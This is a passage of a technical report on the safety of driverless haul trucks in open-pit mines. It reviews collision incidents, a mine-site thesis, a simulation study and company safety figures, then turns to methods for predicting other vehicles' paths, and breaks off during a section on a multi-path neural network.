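At about 11 pm on 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar after heavy rain. An empty truck lost traction, left its lane and slid into the path of a loaded one. AMSJ's *Autonomous mining trucks collide at Jimblebar* gives their speeds as 27 and 14 km/h. BHP blamed the rain for the state of the road. In February 2020, again after rain, a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a ramp.

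The control system had assigned the routes of the trucks in these collisions, so it already had their intended paths. At Jimblebar, the assigned route no longer predicted the empty truck's path once the truck began to slide. A useful forecast would have had to include the tyres' grip on that stretch of road, which is a different problem from predicting what a driver will do.

Pascoe and colleagues note that human drivers at Jimblebar could see the rain, slow down and warn others on the same route, whereas the driverless trucks depended on people to set lower speeds or change the traction settings. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* that a controller indoors may not know a ramp has become slippery until somebody in the pit reports it. They quote a controller who said that one person looked after 25 trucks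 on average and described the work as relentless. At CiDi's figure of around 100 trucks per operator, an operator would have even less time to react to each report of rain, unless other staff took over that job.

Braking can make a slide worse. In February 2016, a truck approaching an excavator lost traction on a recently watered road and left its lane. It returned to the lane and stayed in it for about 45 metres, then crossed the edge again, which triggered an emergency stop. It slid another 20 metres and stopped about 4 metres outside the lane. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide. In May 2018, another truck slid from a wet part of a ramp onto a dry part, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side.

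Predicting other vehicles' paths could still help indirectly. If a truck's system predicts several seconds earlier that a pickup is likely to cross, the truck can slow down gently and may not need to brake hard on a wet ramp. For this purpose, it matters more that the forecast is early than that it is very precise.

### What drivers expected the truck to do

Prediction has the best chance of helping in incidents like the 18 in which a manned vehicle entered a truck's path. Earlier sections described a driver who was looking for a truck's path on a display, another who was watching a screen outside the normal field of view, and a third who probably trusted the truck to stop. The summaries of two other incidents, both involving water carts, give more detail about what the driver believed.

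In March 2016, the operator of a water cart drove onto an active haul road, saw an approaching driverless truck on the screen, decided there was enough room and carried on. The truck's sensors had a poor view of the cart because of the angle of approach. The truck began braking once it detected the cart, but its wheels locked and the two collided.

In June 2019, a water cart entered an intersection at night in front of a driverless truck. A lighting tower was shining at the cart's windscreen, and the operator had misread the truck's location on the display. The cart stopped three metres from the truck.

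In the 2016 case, a straight-line forecast based on the cart's reported position could have slowed the truck earlier, because the cart kept going. It is unclear from the state's summary whether that mine already had the predicted travel capability. If it did, the collision is evidence of the capability's limits.

The 2019 near miss is harder to judge. To brake for this cart without braking for every vehicle that approaches an intersection, the software would have needed to detect some sign that the operator was not going to stop, such as a failure to slow down. Such a sign may appear only in the last few seconds.

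Drivers in these incidents were mistaken, distracted or overconfident, and none of them did what drivers usually do. Software that predicts only the most likely path would therefore tend to be wrong in incidents like these. Multimodal prediction, which covers several possible paths, can include the unlikely one, but the truck then needs a threshold for how probable a path must be before it brakes.

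Water carts were involved in three of the incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, including two of the collisions. This is unsurprising because water carts work on live haul roads instead of just crossing them. Driverless water trucks would still wet the road, but they would remove encounters between driverless haul trucks and water carts with human drivers.

So far these incidents have caused few injuries, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a plausible fatal accident in which a driver trusts a driverless truck to stop and pulls out in front of it on a road where it has just lost traction. Predicting the driver's movements better would help only if it made the truck slow down before the road became too slippery to brake on.

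### Machines that nothing detected

The most thoroughly investigated collision involved a semi-autonomous dozer and a manned excavator, not a haul truck. The dozer hit the excavator on 27 May 2019 at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) shows how several safeguards can be missing at once.

Three dozers were pushing rock in parallel strips while a trainee, alongside an experienced operator, supervised them from a trailer. A person was driving an excavator behind the strips. A windrow should have separated the two operations, but it was missing at the end of one strip. The excavator lacked the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its own tracking system. After a meal break, the excavator operator believed all the dozers had moved to the other end of the area, but one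 had not, and a pile of material blocked the operator's view of it.

The dozer reversed into the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. It kept driving toward its programmed position and hit the excavator several more times. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact because its tracks were slipping. The trainee had been dealing with a fault on another dozer. The excavator operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the access ladder was damaged.

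The dozer's control system did not have the excavator's position, so no method of predicting the excavator's path could have worked. The mine's risk assessment had identified collision-avoidance equipment as an option, but the mine had decided it was not reasonably practicable. After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that gives an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20 metres. The system also stops a dozer if the excavator enters the dozer's strip. With this system, the mine no longer needed the windrows.

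The rule needs almost no forecasting because dozers move slowly. The same distance would be too short for haul trucks, since the truck in the braking example needs about twice that distance to stop from 40 km/h on level ground.

Western Australia's database contains another collision with an undetected or misjudged object. In October 2018, a driverless drill rig moving to a new drilling area hit a parked light vehicle, so the rig had no path to predict. The mine stopped the rest of the driverless fleet while it tested the detection systems, but the summary gives no cause.

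### Pascoe's study of one mine

Todd Pascoe had access to many more incidents than the regulators publish. In a doctoral thesis at Curtin University, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, Pascoe (2020) compared the causes of incidents at the Jimblebar mine with the experiences of people who worked around the trucks. Jimblebar was converting its haul trucks from human drivers to driverless operation.

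Pascoe and colleagues read 1,223 incident records from the mine's own database for the financial years 2014 to 2018. They found 998 incidents that involved haul trucks, 566 with human-driven trucks and 432 with driverless ones, and classified each by type and hazard.

The search at first covered only health and safety records, and it missed some incidents that the researchers already knew about. The mine had filed many of the driverless incidents under financial losses, presumably because nobody had been in the truck. A safety review that skipped these records would have left out near misses that could have killed someone in a different place.

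The table compares the five most common types of incident for each kind of truck.

| Human-driven trucks | Number | Driverless trucks | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver injured in or on the truck | 136 | Truck left its assigned lane | 190 |
| Another machine hit the truck | 135 | System detected a possible collision with another machine | 135 |
| Driver broke a procedure | 102 | Truck hit another machine or was hit by one | 32 |
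| Driver failed to give way to another truck | 74 | Someone broke a procedure for using the system | 31 |
| Truck hit a road divider | 54 | Truck stopped suddenly for an object | 14 |

Permission control eliminated failures to give way between haul trucks, which supports the case for fixed rules where the control system directs both vehicles. Leaving the lane was by far the most common problem for driverless trucks. Road conditions were the leading hazard, in 116 incidents, while loss of communication accounted for 38. Better prediction of other vehicles' paths would not directly address these problems.

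It could be more relevant to the 135 possible collisions the system detected. Most of them did not end in contact, so they show both the safeguards working and drivers getting too close. Such events also rarely appear in a regulator's database.

#### Dozers and graders more than pickups

The hazards in the study also give some idea of which vehicles a truck would most need to predict. Machines cleaning up spilled rock around the excavators were the main hazard in 66 of the driverless incidents, machines maintaining the roads in 22, and light vehicles in only five. These figures don't account for how many of each there were or how severe a collision would have been, and a pickup protects its driver far less than a dozer does. Still, a system that predicted only the paths of pickups at junctions would miss many of these hazards.

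Clean-up machines are difficult to predict because they keep turning and reversing in a small space. In three incidents, a machine's symbol in the control system suddenly flipped to face the other way and a truck reacted, though the machine may hardly have moved. Software that extends a vehicle's path in the direction it is facing will predict badly when the recorded direction is wrong. Learned prediction might do better if it could recognise the back-and-forth pattern of clean-up work.

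In some incidents, a person failed to predict what the truck would do. The dozer operators, for example, were surprised by a new lane beside the excavator. Giving the operator more warning, or holding the truck until the operator agreed, would address this more directly than predicting the dozer's path.

#### Rates that do not add up

Pascoe and colleagues report 968 incidents per million hours for human-driven trucks and 866 for driverless ones, a difference of about 11%. They also report that the rate for the whole site fell by 91%, from 589 in the first year to 51 in the last. These figures cannot all be right, because the average for the whole period, 921, is higher than the highest rate in any single year, 858. The counts and descriptions of incidents are more useful than the rates.

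Even accurate incident rates would combine very different events. A truck that drifts half a metre out of an empty lane counts as one incident, just as an injury does. The software also detects every departure from the lane, whereas a human driver might never have reported a slight drift.

#### What the workers said

Between January 2018 and February 2019, Pascoe interviewed 25 of the roughly 450 people who worked with the driverless trucks. They included equipment operators, trainers, supervisors and system designers. Seventeen said that automation had introduced new hazards, but the median trust rating was still 9 out of 10. Twenty-two said that an incident or an unexpected situation had not changed how much they trusted the trucks. Many reasoned that a truck only does what somebody has told it to do, so the fault must lie with a person.

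Pascoe worked for the mine, which may have helped people speak openly or made them more careful about criticising the system. The sample is also too small to give precise percentages for the workforce. The descriptions of what people did around the trucks are more useful than the scores.

Some grader operators drove straight at an oncoming driverless truck until it stopped, then pulled away at the last minute. Workers had not seen this behavior when the trucks had drivers. Recordings of people driving around human-driven trucks may therefore be poor training data for a system that predicts vehicles' paths, because people drive differently once they trust a truck to stop.

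More dangerously, a predictor trained on the newer behaviour could learn that graders always pull away. A truck that used it to cancel stops would then keep going, even though the grader operators drove that way because they were counting on the truck to stop.

Several workers trusted the driverless trucks largely because the display showed where the trucks were going. In their experience, a human driver might turn without warning or be too tired to notice them, while a driverless truck kept to the path on the screen. But more than three years after the water-cart collision, workers still described intersections that were on the digital map but not marked on the ground.

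### What the reports leave out

The published incidents are a small and uneven selection. About two-thirds of the world's driverless haul trucks are in China, but the detailed reports come from Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 incident records from the United States for 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment, probably because few American mines used such equipment at the time. The result is therefore not evidence that those mines were safer.

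The short summaries can also be wrong about the cause. Western Australia's database lists the two trucks that moved off in December 2019 as having lost communication. The full investigation found that they had kept communication and had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost it. Anyone sorting incidents from the summaries alone would have blamed the trucks' own radio link and missed the mistake that put the operators in danger. Most of the 53 incidents have no full public investigation to correct such errors.

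News reports often leave out even more. In July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one worker and leaving another with life-threatening injuries. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) does not mention whether the truck had a driver, so the accident cannot count as evidence for or against driverless trucks.

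Western Australia's database also does not include the hours or kilometres the trucks drove. The number of driverless trucks in Australia grew from a handful in 2010 to about 700 in 2022, so a rise in reported incidents could just mean there were more trucks. Without these figures, nobody can calculate from the database how often a manned vehicle crosses a truck's path, or whether this became rarer after mines introduced the predicted travel capability.

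Even if the operating hours were known, seven collisions between driverless trucks and manned vehicles would be too few for a precise estimate of the risk. If such collisions happen independently, a count of seven is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 3 to 14 over the same length of time. If a new prediction method halved the risk, it might take many years of reports like these to detect the change.

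## Risk models and site data on collisions

Seven collisions in eleven years are too few to compare the risk from driverless trucks with the risk from manned ones. Researchers therefore use simulation and alerts from collision-avoidance equipment, while mining companies publish safety figures from their own sites. Most of these figures indicate that driverless trucks are much safer, but one of the biggest differences is mostly an assumption.

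### A simulated mine in Nevada

Goli and colleagues simulated an open-pit mine in Nevada with three fleets, one manned, one with 20% driverless trucks and one fully driverless. They used discrete-event simulation, which jumps from one event to the next, such as a truck reaching a shovel or a junction. The trucks normally travelled at 25 km/h and took four minutes to load and one minute to dump. A collision could happen when a truck reached a junction that another truck occupied. After a collision, both trucks left the fleet for repairs and rejoined it later.

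After 323 runs, the average annual probability of a collision was 0.209 for the manned fleet, 0.188 for the mixed fleet and 0.017 for the driverless fleet. The driverless figure is 91.7% lower than the manned figure, which assumes recently hired drivers on the morning shift. It is about 87% lower than the figure for the same drivers on the night shift.

Goli and colleagues calculated the underlying accident rate from US records for 2009 to 2021. They used text-sorting software to pick out collisions between trucks, then divided each year's count by the number of operating mines. Their inputs imply a rate of about 0.009 collisions per mine in 2011 and 0.059 in 2019. This rate doesn't account for how much the trucks drove, so a quarry with two trucks counts as much as a copper mine with a hundred.

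Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no incidents involving automated mining equipment in these records for 2010 to 2020, so the records could not provide a rate for driverless trucks.

### How the inputs fix the result

For the manned fleet, Goli and colleagues calculate the accident probability as

experience factor × shift factor × accident rate.

The experience factor is 0.69 for drivers with up to five years' experience, 0.23 for those with 6 to 16 years and 0.08 for those with more. The shift factor is 0.52 in the morning, 0.28 in the afternoon and 0.20 at night. For the driverless fleet, the model omits both factors and multiplies the accident rate by 0.01.

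For a new driver on the morning shift, the driverless input is therefore 0.01 / (0.69 × 0.52), or 2.8% of the manned one, which gives the driverless fleet a 97% advantage from this input alone. The table shows the same calculation for the other drivers and shifts.

| Driver's experience | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 2.8% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| 6–16 years | 8.4% | 16% | 22% |
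| 17 years or more | 24% | 45% | 63% |

In the last cell, a veteran driver at night is not much more dangerous than a driverless truck. This is an artefact of using shares of past injuries, rather than injury rates, for the two factors. If 69% of drivers had five years' experience or less, a 69% share of the injuries would mean they were no more dangerous than other drivers. The morning shift may likewise have more injuries simply because more people work then. Goli and colleagues suggest that good visibility makes drivers overconfident in the morning, but the difference between shifts is already in the inputs.

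Multiplying the shares gives only the part of the accident rate that falls on one group of drivers in one shift, whereas the driverless figure covers the whole fleet all day. This mismatch makes the driverless trucks look worse than they would if whole fleets were compared. The driverless input would then be 1% of the manned one.

The main problem is the assumption by Goli and colleagues that full automation removes 99% of accidents. They keep the remaining 1% so that the equation does not give zero. They also attribute 85% of truck accidents to human error, so removing it would leave 15%, the figure they use for driverless trucks in the mixed fleet. In the model, each driverless truck therefore becomes 15 times safer when the last manned truck leaves. With 15% in both cases, the driverless input would be 42% of the value for a new driver in the morning instead of 2.8%.

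Even 15% may be too low, because that figure leaves out any new kinds of accident that driverless trucks add, such as the slides at Jimblebar after a lost radio link.

The driverless fleet's figure is 2.8% of the manned fleet's in the inputs and 8.3% in the results, so the simulation narrows the gap by scaling the inputs unevenly. For 2009, the collision probability is about 17 times the input for the manned fleet in the morning and about 50 times the input for the driverless fleet. Goli and colleagues repeated the runs with different random numbers and slightly different inputs, and the results changed by less than 3%. This shows that the simulation is stable, but it does not support the 1%.

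They also sort the probabilities into four risk classes and put the driverless fleet in the safest class, below 0.001, under all conditions. But the fleet's simulated collision probabilities range from 0.004 to 0.029, and in nine of the 13 years they belong in the class labelled "likely". Only the inputs are below 0.001, so the ratings seem to be based on the assumptions instead of the results.

### The missing danger in the mixed fleet

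For the mixed fleet, Goli and colleagues use a weighted average of the values for the two kinds of truck: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.83. This input is 17% lower than for the manned fleet, and the simulated collision probability is 10% lower. They mention a correction factor for the risk of interaction between human-driven and driverless trucks, but none of their equations includes it.

The danger when two trucks meet depends on whether each is manned or driverless. If trucks meet at random in a fleet that is 20% driverless, 64% of meetings are between two manned trucks, 32% are between a manned and a driverless truck, and 4% are between two driverless trucks. Using the weighted average amounts to assuming that a meeting between a manned and a driverless truck is 0.575 times as dangerous as one between two manned trucks, which is halfway between the values for two manned trucks (1) and two driverless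 trucks (0.15).

If a meeting between a driverless truck and a manned one were more than about 11% more dangerous than a meeting between two manned trucks, the mixed fleet would have more collisions than the manned one. Such a meeting could be safer, because permission control makes the driverless truck's path predictable, or more dangerous, because some people drive less carefully around a truck that they expect to stop. The simulation cannot settle this because the relative danger of these meetings was an assumed input to its weighted average.

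It also contains no pickups, graders or water carts. These are the vehicles whose paths a driverless truck would most need to predict, so the 91.7% has little bearing on whether prediction is necessary.

### Which junctions concentrate risk

The simulation is more useful for comparing places within the mine. With all three fleets, the most dangerous junction was the main crossing where trucks enter the mine, followed by the junction leading to the digging area. The junctions near the dumps had the lowest risk. This ranking comes from the layout and traffic, so it does not depend on the 1% figure.

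Goli and colleagues give the main crossing a collision probability of 0.981 for the manned fleet in the morning. This is presumably a total over the 13 simulated years, since the whole mine averages only 0.209 a year. If so, the crossing accounts for about 36% of the mine's expected collisions.

A mine could use a model like this to test a layout before building it, for example by comparing how often two trucks would arrive together at a crossroads and at a pair of staggered T-junctions. This simulation checks for collisions only at junctions, so a mine could not use it to decide whether junctions need more attention than ramps or dumps.

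### Late braking in Brazil and Peru

Real traffic data can show what drivers do at junctions before anyone collides. In *Adaptive Context-Aware Multi-Expert System for a Mine Safety Digital Twin*, presented at the 2026 World Mining Congress, Gutarra Sanchez, Calla and colleagues analysed three months of alerts from collision-avoidance equipment at iron mines in Brazil and copper mines in Peru. They all work for Hexagon, which sells the equipment.

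The data set contains several thousand alerts, including many between haul trucks and light vehicles. The equipment logged the positions and movements of both vehicles for each alert. The software divides each mine into zones, such as haul roads, loading areas and dumps, and gives every alert a severity from 0 to 100%. The rules differ by zone because a gap of a few metres between vehicles is normal beside a shovel but alarming on a haul road.

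The rules use fuzzy logic, which measures how far a condition applies instead of setting a sharp limit. With a sharp limit of 30 km/h, 29 km/h would count as safe and 31 km/h as dangerous. In a fuzzy system, both speeds count as partly high, and the software combines this with other conditions.

About 2 to 3% of the alerts were high severity. The worst places were mainly intersections that haul trucks shared with light vehicles. Light-vehicle drivers there often braked late as they approached a truck's path and stayed in its blind spots. In typical cases, the vehicles were only a few metres apart. Gutarra Sanchez and colleagues recommended moving the stop controls and reorganising the traffic at such places.

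Late braking makes a vehicle's path harder to predict, because a pickup whose driver intends to stop at the last moment moves much like one whose driver has not seen the truck. A better-placed stop line might get drivers to brake earlier, which would help both the prediction software and the people in the trucks.

#### What the severity score measures

To check the scores, a specialist in collision-avoidance systems classified the interactions as high-priority or routine. The software flagged 97.2% of the high-priority interactions and 9.5% of the routine ones. Gutarra Sanchez and colleagues also report a precision of around 90%, meaning that the specialist classified about nine in ten of the flagged interactions as high-priority.

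These figures cannot all describe the same set of alerts. If the software flags 9.5% of routine interactions, it must flag at least 9.5% of all interactions, not 2 to 3%. A precision of 90% would be consistent with a test sample containing about as many high-priority interactions as routine ones. If only 2.5% of interactions were high-priority, the same error rates would make about four in five flags false alarms.

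The software also missed some very close encounters. In one type, a vehicle travelling through an intersection at 24 to 28 km/h came within 2 to 3 metres of another that was barely moving, a gap it would cover in about a third of a second. These encounters scored around 75%, just short of the high class.

The severity score is based on expert opinion. Specialists in mine safety and collision avoidance supplied the software's rules, and a specialist judged its output. Their agreement makes the software useful for finding the few dozen alerts in every thousand that deserve a closer look, but does not show that high scores come before collisions. The software also adjusts its scale to recent traffic, so if all drivers gradually sped up, the speed that counts as high could rise too. A mine comparing the years before and after automation would therefore have to freeze the scale.

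### How people die around haul trucks

Studying only fatal accidents removes the need to decide what counts as severe. In *Why Do Haul Truck Fatal Accidents Keep Occurring?*, Bellanca, Ryan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 91 fatal haul truck accidents in the United States from 2005 to 2018. Haul trucks were involved in 6 of the country's 28 fatal mining accidents in 2017 and 6 of 27 in 2018.

The researchers drew a bow-tie diagram for each accident, with the loss of control in the middle, the causes on one side and the consequences on the other. In most of the accidents, the truck collided with its surroundings, not with another vehicle.

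NIOSH summarised an overlapping set of 152 fatal events from 1995 to 2014. Truck drivers made up 76% of the victims and nearby workers 24%. Loss of control of the truck, for example by speeding, hitting a berm or dozing off, accounted for 42% of the deaths. Only 11%, or about 17 people in 20 years, died because a haul truck hit them.

This is a stronger argument for driverless trucks than the simulation because it doesn't depend on an assumed accident rate. If an unoccupied truck goes over the edge of a dump, there is no one in the cab to be killed. The 76% is still an upper limit on the benefit, since mechanics and recovery crews sometimes have to board or drive the trucks.

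At most about a tenth of these deaths could have depended on how well a truck predicted other people's movements. After full automation, however, nearly everyone still at risk would be outside the haul trucks, so such deaths would probably make up a larger share of a smaller total. Of the people killed in US haul truck accidents from 2003 to 2017 whose deaths a collision warning system might have prevented, most were in light vehicles.

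None of these statistics includes the hours that trucks drove or a comparison with driverless trucks.

### What mining companies report

The companies that run or build driverless trucks publish more favourable figures. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce several from Rio Tinto and BHP. Mining Magazine's *Rio Tinto hits autonomous milestone* has an older claim from Rio Tinto, and Open Autonomy, a trade blog, repeats one from Caterpillar.

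| Who supplied it | Result with driverless trucks | Compared with | Measure of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto | 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours | 2.76 at its manned sites | Truck hours |
| BHP | 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar | Its mines without driverless trucks | None given |
| BHP | 65% fewer events that could have killed someone, 2018 to 2022 | The same iron-ore division in 2018 | None given |
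| Pascoe and colleagues, from Jimblebar's records | 91% fewer haul-truck incidents per hour, 2014 to 2018 | The same mine in 2014 | Truck hours, but the rates conflict |
| Rio Tinto | No injuries attributed to the trucks by about 2018 | Nothing | None given |
| Caterpillar | No lost-time injuries in 90 million miles | Nothing | Distance |

Rio Tinto's near-miss rates are the best of these because they are adjusted for hours and compare two groups of mines within one company. They are also probably the main basis for the view that driverless trucks have about a tenth of the collision risk of manned ones. But as Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out, most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, and the manned sites may differ in other ways. Differences in roads, training and willingness to report near misses could explain part of the gap.

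The definition of a near miss matters even more. At Rio Tinto's rate of 0.27 per million hours, a fleet of 50 trucks that each ran 6,000 hours a year would have one near miss every 12 years. Jimblebar's system detected 135 possible collisions in roughly half a million driverless hours, or about 270 per million, which is a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate. Even if the figure for Jimblebar's hours is badly wrong, the two companies must be counting very different events.

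BHP's 75% figure compares one mine with others, which may have different layouts and traffic. The 65% figure covers BHP's whole iron-ore division in Western Australia. BHP attributes that improvement only partly to automation, and was also introducing an anti-collision programme for mobile equipment.

The 91% fall at Jimblebar is the least convincing result. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite it as an example of the lower collision risk with driverless trucks, but the rate rose at first, and almost all of the fall came in the final year, when it dropped from 540 incidents per million hours to 51. Gradually replacing drivers would normally produce a steadier decline, so a change in how the mine counted hours or incidents seems at least as likely an explanation. If the driverless trucks' rate was only 11% below that of the manned trucks, replacing every manned truck could cut the rate by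 at most 11%.

Caterpillar's record of no lost-time injuries in 90 million miles makes a true rate above one per 30 million miles unlikely, because even at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. Without the injury rate for manned trucks on similar roads, the record does not show how much safer the driverless trucks are.

Injury figures also include harm such as back injuries from a jolting cab, which automation prevents even if the truck is no better at avoiding pickups.

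### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start with the same position recorder on every vehicle, with or without a driver, so that the count of near misses does not depend on who reports them. Collision-avoidance equipment like that in Brazil and Peru could record these positions if the mine installed it well before converting any trucks to driverless operation.

For each fleet, the mine would then need to record:

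- how often vehicles meet, by type of pair, such as a driverless truck and a pickup or two manned trucks
- how close they came, how fast they were going and who braked, on a severity scale that stays fixed
- the place and conditions, including the type of junction, the gradient, rain, recent watering and the time of day
- any harm, with separate totals for people in haul trucks, people in other vehicles and people on foot

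Counting meetings between vehicles matters because the collision rate per truck hour can mislead on its own. A mine that closes half its roads to pickups will have fewer collisions per truck hour even if each remaining meeting is just as dangerous. This reduction is a real benefit, but it comes from keeping vehicles apart, and a mine could get some of it without buying driverless trucks. The simulation of the mixed fleet also lacks a figure for the danger per meeting between a manned vehicle and a driverless truck.

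Comparing one mine before and after conversion also cannot isolate the effect of driverless trucks, because mines often rebuild junctions, restrict access and retrain everyone when they introduce them, and the weather can change from year to year. A better design would follow several mines that convert at different times and compare each with those that have not yet converted. Mines where driverless and human-driven trucks work together for a long period would be especially useful, because all the types of meeting between vehicles occur there on the same roads and in the same weather.

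The amount of driving needed depends heavily on how common the event is. If events were as rare as near misses at Rio Tinto's manned sites, researchers would need about 17 million truck hours before a change and the same after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the change had halved the rate, at the usual 5% significance level. The fleet of 50 trucks would take 57 years to drive that many hours before the change, and another 57 after it. If events were as common as the possible collisions at Jimblebar, about seven months before and seven months after would be enough, provided that the events were independent of each other.

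Counting frequent events, such as late braking, is therefore the only practical way to compare fleets within a few years, but the counts are useful only if they are related to collisions. Mines could check this by testing whether junctions with more late braking go on to have more collisions. They would probably need to pool their records, because a single mine is unlikely to have enough collisions.

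## Predicting other vehicles' paths: tests on recorded data

A mine can use alerts and near misses to identify dangerous junctions, but a truck approaching a junction has to respond to a particular driver. Trajectory prediction estimates where that driver's vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Researchers usually test it on recorded drives. They give the software the start of a drive, have it forecast the rest, and measure the distance between the forecast and the actual path.

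### The argument for prediction

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving on Unstructured Roads*, argue that driverless trucks need accurate predictions because they share mine roads with human drivers, whose paths are hard to guess. Their argument has five steps, some much better supported than others.

1. Human drivers use the same roads as driverless trucks. This is true of any mine with mixed traffic. At a fully separated mine, the argument ends here.
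2. Unmarked roads and irregular junctions leave these drivers many possible paths. The ground certainly allows them, but only recorded data can show how many of them drivers use.
3. A heavy truck takes seconds to stop. The braking arithmetic settles this.
4. The truck therefore has to start braking before the other vehicle's path is evident. This needs evidence, because some drivers reveal a turn early by slowing down or swinging wide.
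5. Software can forecast the path early and accurately enough to improve the truck's braking. This needs the most evidence, because a truck could also brake for every vehicle that comes near, and a forecast has to do better than that simple rule.

The alerts that Gutarra Sanchez and colleagues analysed suggest that paths often become evident late, since light-vehicle drivers tended to brake only as they neared a truck's path. But the signs sometimes come early enough to act on. Australia's Mining Monthly's *Speed factor in trainee's near miss* describes two haul trucks approaching a T-intersection. The driver with right of way noticed that the other truck was not slowing down and, forecasting its path from its speed alone, braked hard and sounded the horn.

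Traffic rules make some paths unlikely but not impossible. Australia's Mining Monthly also reports that a haul truck driver took the wrong side of the road at a junction where one haul road crossed three others. Each of those three had a separate roadway for each direction, so the driver faced six roadways at one intersection.

Path prediction could probably prevent only a modest share of serious accidents. In *Human systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction*, Burgess Limerick counts 34 deaths in truck collisions at surface mines since 1990. Eleven people died when trucks drove over light vehicles parked near them, six when trucks drove over light vehicles waiting at intersections, and seven when trucks hit moving light vehicles at intersections. Avoiding a stationary vehicle requires detecting it rather than predicting its path, so prediction is relevant mainly to the seven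 deaths involving moving light vehicles, and perhaps to some of the ten deaths outside these groups.

### Forecasting from speed and direction

The simplest forecasts use only physics. A constant-velocity model assumes that the vehicle will keep its speed and direction, and a constant-turn-rate model assumes that it will keep turning at its current rate. Both need accurate estimates of the vehicle's current motion, but position reports are noisy, so engineers usually combine the model with a Kalman filter.

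Each time a new report arrives, the filter predicts what it should contain and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. If the filter predicts a speed of 20 km/h, the receiver reports 24 km/h and both are equally uncertain, then K is one half and the new estimate is 22 km/h. An extended Kalman filter does the same for curved motion. To predict motion several seconds ahead, the software repeats the prediction step without new measurements, and the uncertainty grows at every step.

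As with a simple safety envelope, problems arise at junctions. Suppose the pickup from the earlier example, travelling at 20 km/h, is about to make a right-angle turn with a radius of 20 metres. As the turn begins, the measured turn rate is still zero, so both models put the pickup 33 metres straight ahead after six seconds. By then, the pickup has finished the turn and is about 26 metres from that point. Halfway through the turn, the constant-turn-rate model has a six-second error of about 8 metres, compared with 20 metres for the straight line. The remaining error arises because the model continues the turn after the pickup has lined up with the new road.

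One remedy is to run several filters at once, each assuming the driver is doing something different, and give more weight to those that fit the vehicle's movements. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory prediction of human-driven vehicles on the basis of risk field theory*, do this for junctions without signals, though not specifically in mines. Their method also estimates how much risk the driver is willing to accept, which might help with a driver who pulls out in front of trucks because the trucks always stop.

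Simple warning rules have caused many nuisance alarms in working mines. Pollard (2023), in *Collision Awareness System Operational Integration*, a presentation from the mining company Glencore, lists situations that produced them, including dozers cleaning up around diggers, light vehicles parking beside the machines they service, and haul trucks meeting on a switchback with a banked island in the middle. A straight-line forecast can fail on the switchback because the two trucks may point at each other for a few seconds, although the road will take them past on opposite sides of the island. Glencore adjusted the system for such situations, using trends in the data and feedback from drivers.

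### The University of Sydney's work on context

Researchers at the University of Sydney tried to solve this problem years before neural networks became the usual tool. Worrall's doctoral thesis, *Providing situation awareness in complex multi-vehicle operations*, used digitised maps and a model of how vehicles move to predict their positions and filter out false alarms. Several mines in Australia and Indonesia installed systems based on this work.

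*A Context-Based Approach to Vehicle Behavior Prediction* (Worrall, Agamennoni and colleagues, 2012) starts from the premise that judging risk requires knowing where a vehicle is as well as how it is moving. A pickup that slows to 10 km/h may be giving way if it is near a junction, or parking if it is near a workshop. The researchers derived this context from position data the vehicles had already recorded, then used it to infer what each driver was doing. They demonstrated the method on data from a mining fleet in normal operation. The longer-term aim was to warn drivers and eventually to take over some control when the risk became unacceptable.

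Drivers also react to each other, which complicates the inference. If each of ten vehicles can give way, go ahead or turn off, there are 59,049 combinations. In *Estimation of Multivehicle Dynamics by Considering Contextual Information*, Agamennoni, Nieto and Nebot (2012) built a probabilistic model of interacting drivers. The memory the model requires grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles. They tested it on data from a group of real vehicles.

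A third project predicted vehicles' positions much further ahead. Shan's *Cooperative Vehicle Tracking in Large Environments* estimated where vehicles were in mines too large for full radio coverage. The method combined typical speeds along each road with the chance that a vehicle had stopped. It also used negative information, inferring that a vehicle that had not passed a collection point was probably still somewhere before that point. These estimates help a dispatcher schedule trucks, but they are too coarse for deciding whether a truck should brake.

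Predictors that rely on context need an accurate map. In *Haul Road Mapping from GPS Traces*, Seiler (2022) tested publicly available methods for drawing a mine's road network from truck positions, found shortcomings in all of them, and so added a step that cleans up the result geometrically. When a mine moves a junction, a predictor that relies on context can predict the wrong path with high confidence, whereas a straight-line forecast is no less accurate than before.

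### A network that forecasts several paths

Li and colleagues, at Beihang University in Beijing, treat prediction as an image-processing task. For each vehicle, they draw an overhead picture of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Each pixel covers 10 centimetres, so the picture shows a square of ground 120 metres across. Drivable ground is white and everything else is black. A red shape marks the vehicle, with 30 metres of ground behind it, 90 metres in front and 60 metres on each side. Fainter red shapes mark its positions at half-second intervals over the previous 2.5 seconds.

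Li and colleagues used MobileNet-v2, a fairly small convolutional neural network, to convert the picture into a list of features. This kind of network finds patterns by sliding small filters over an image. They added the vehicle's speed, acceleration and turn rate to the features, and a few further layers turned these inputs into several possible paths with a probability for each. Each path is a series of future positions with two coordinates each, so five paths of six positions, plus their probabilities, make 65 numbers.

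#### Training on the best path

Training such a network by penalising every predicted path for its error, weighted by the path's probability, often makes the paths nearly identical. They end up close to an average, which may be a path that no driver would take.

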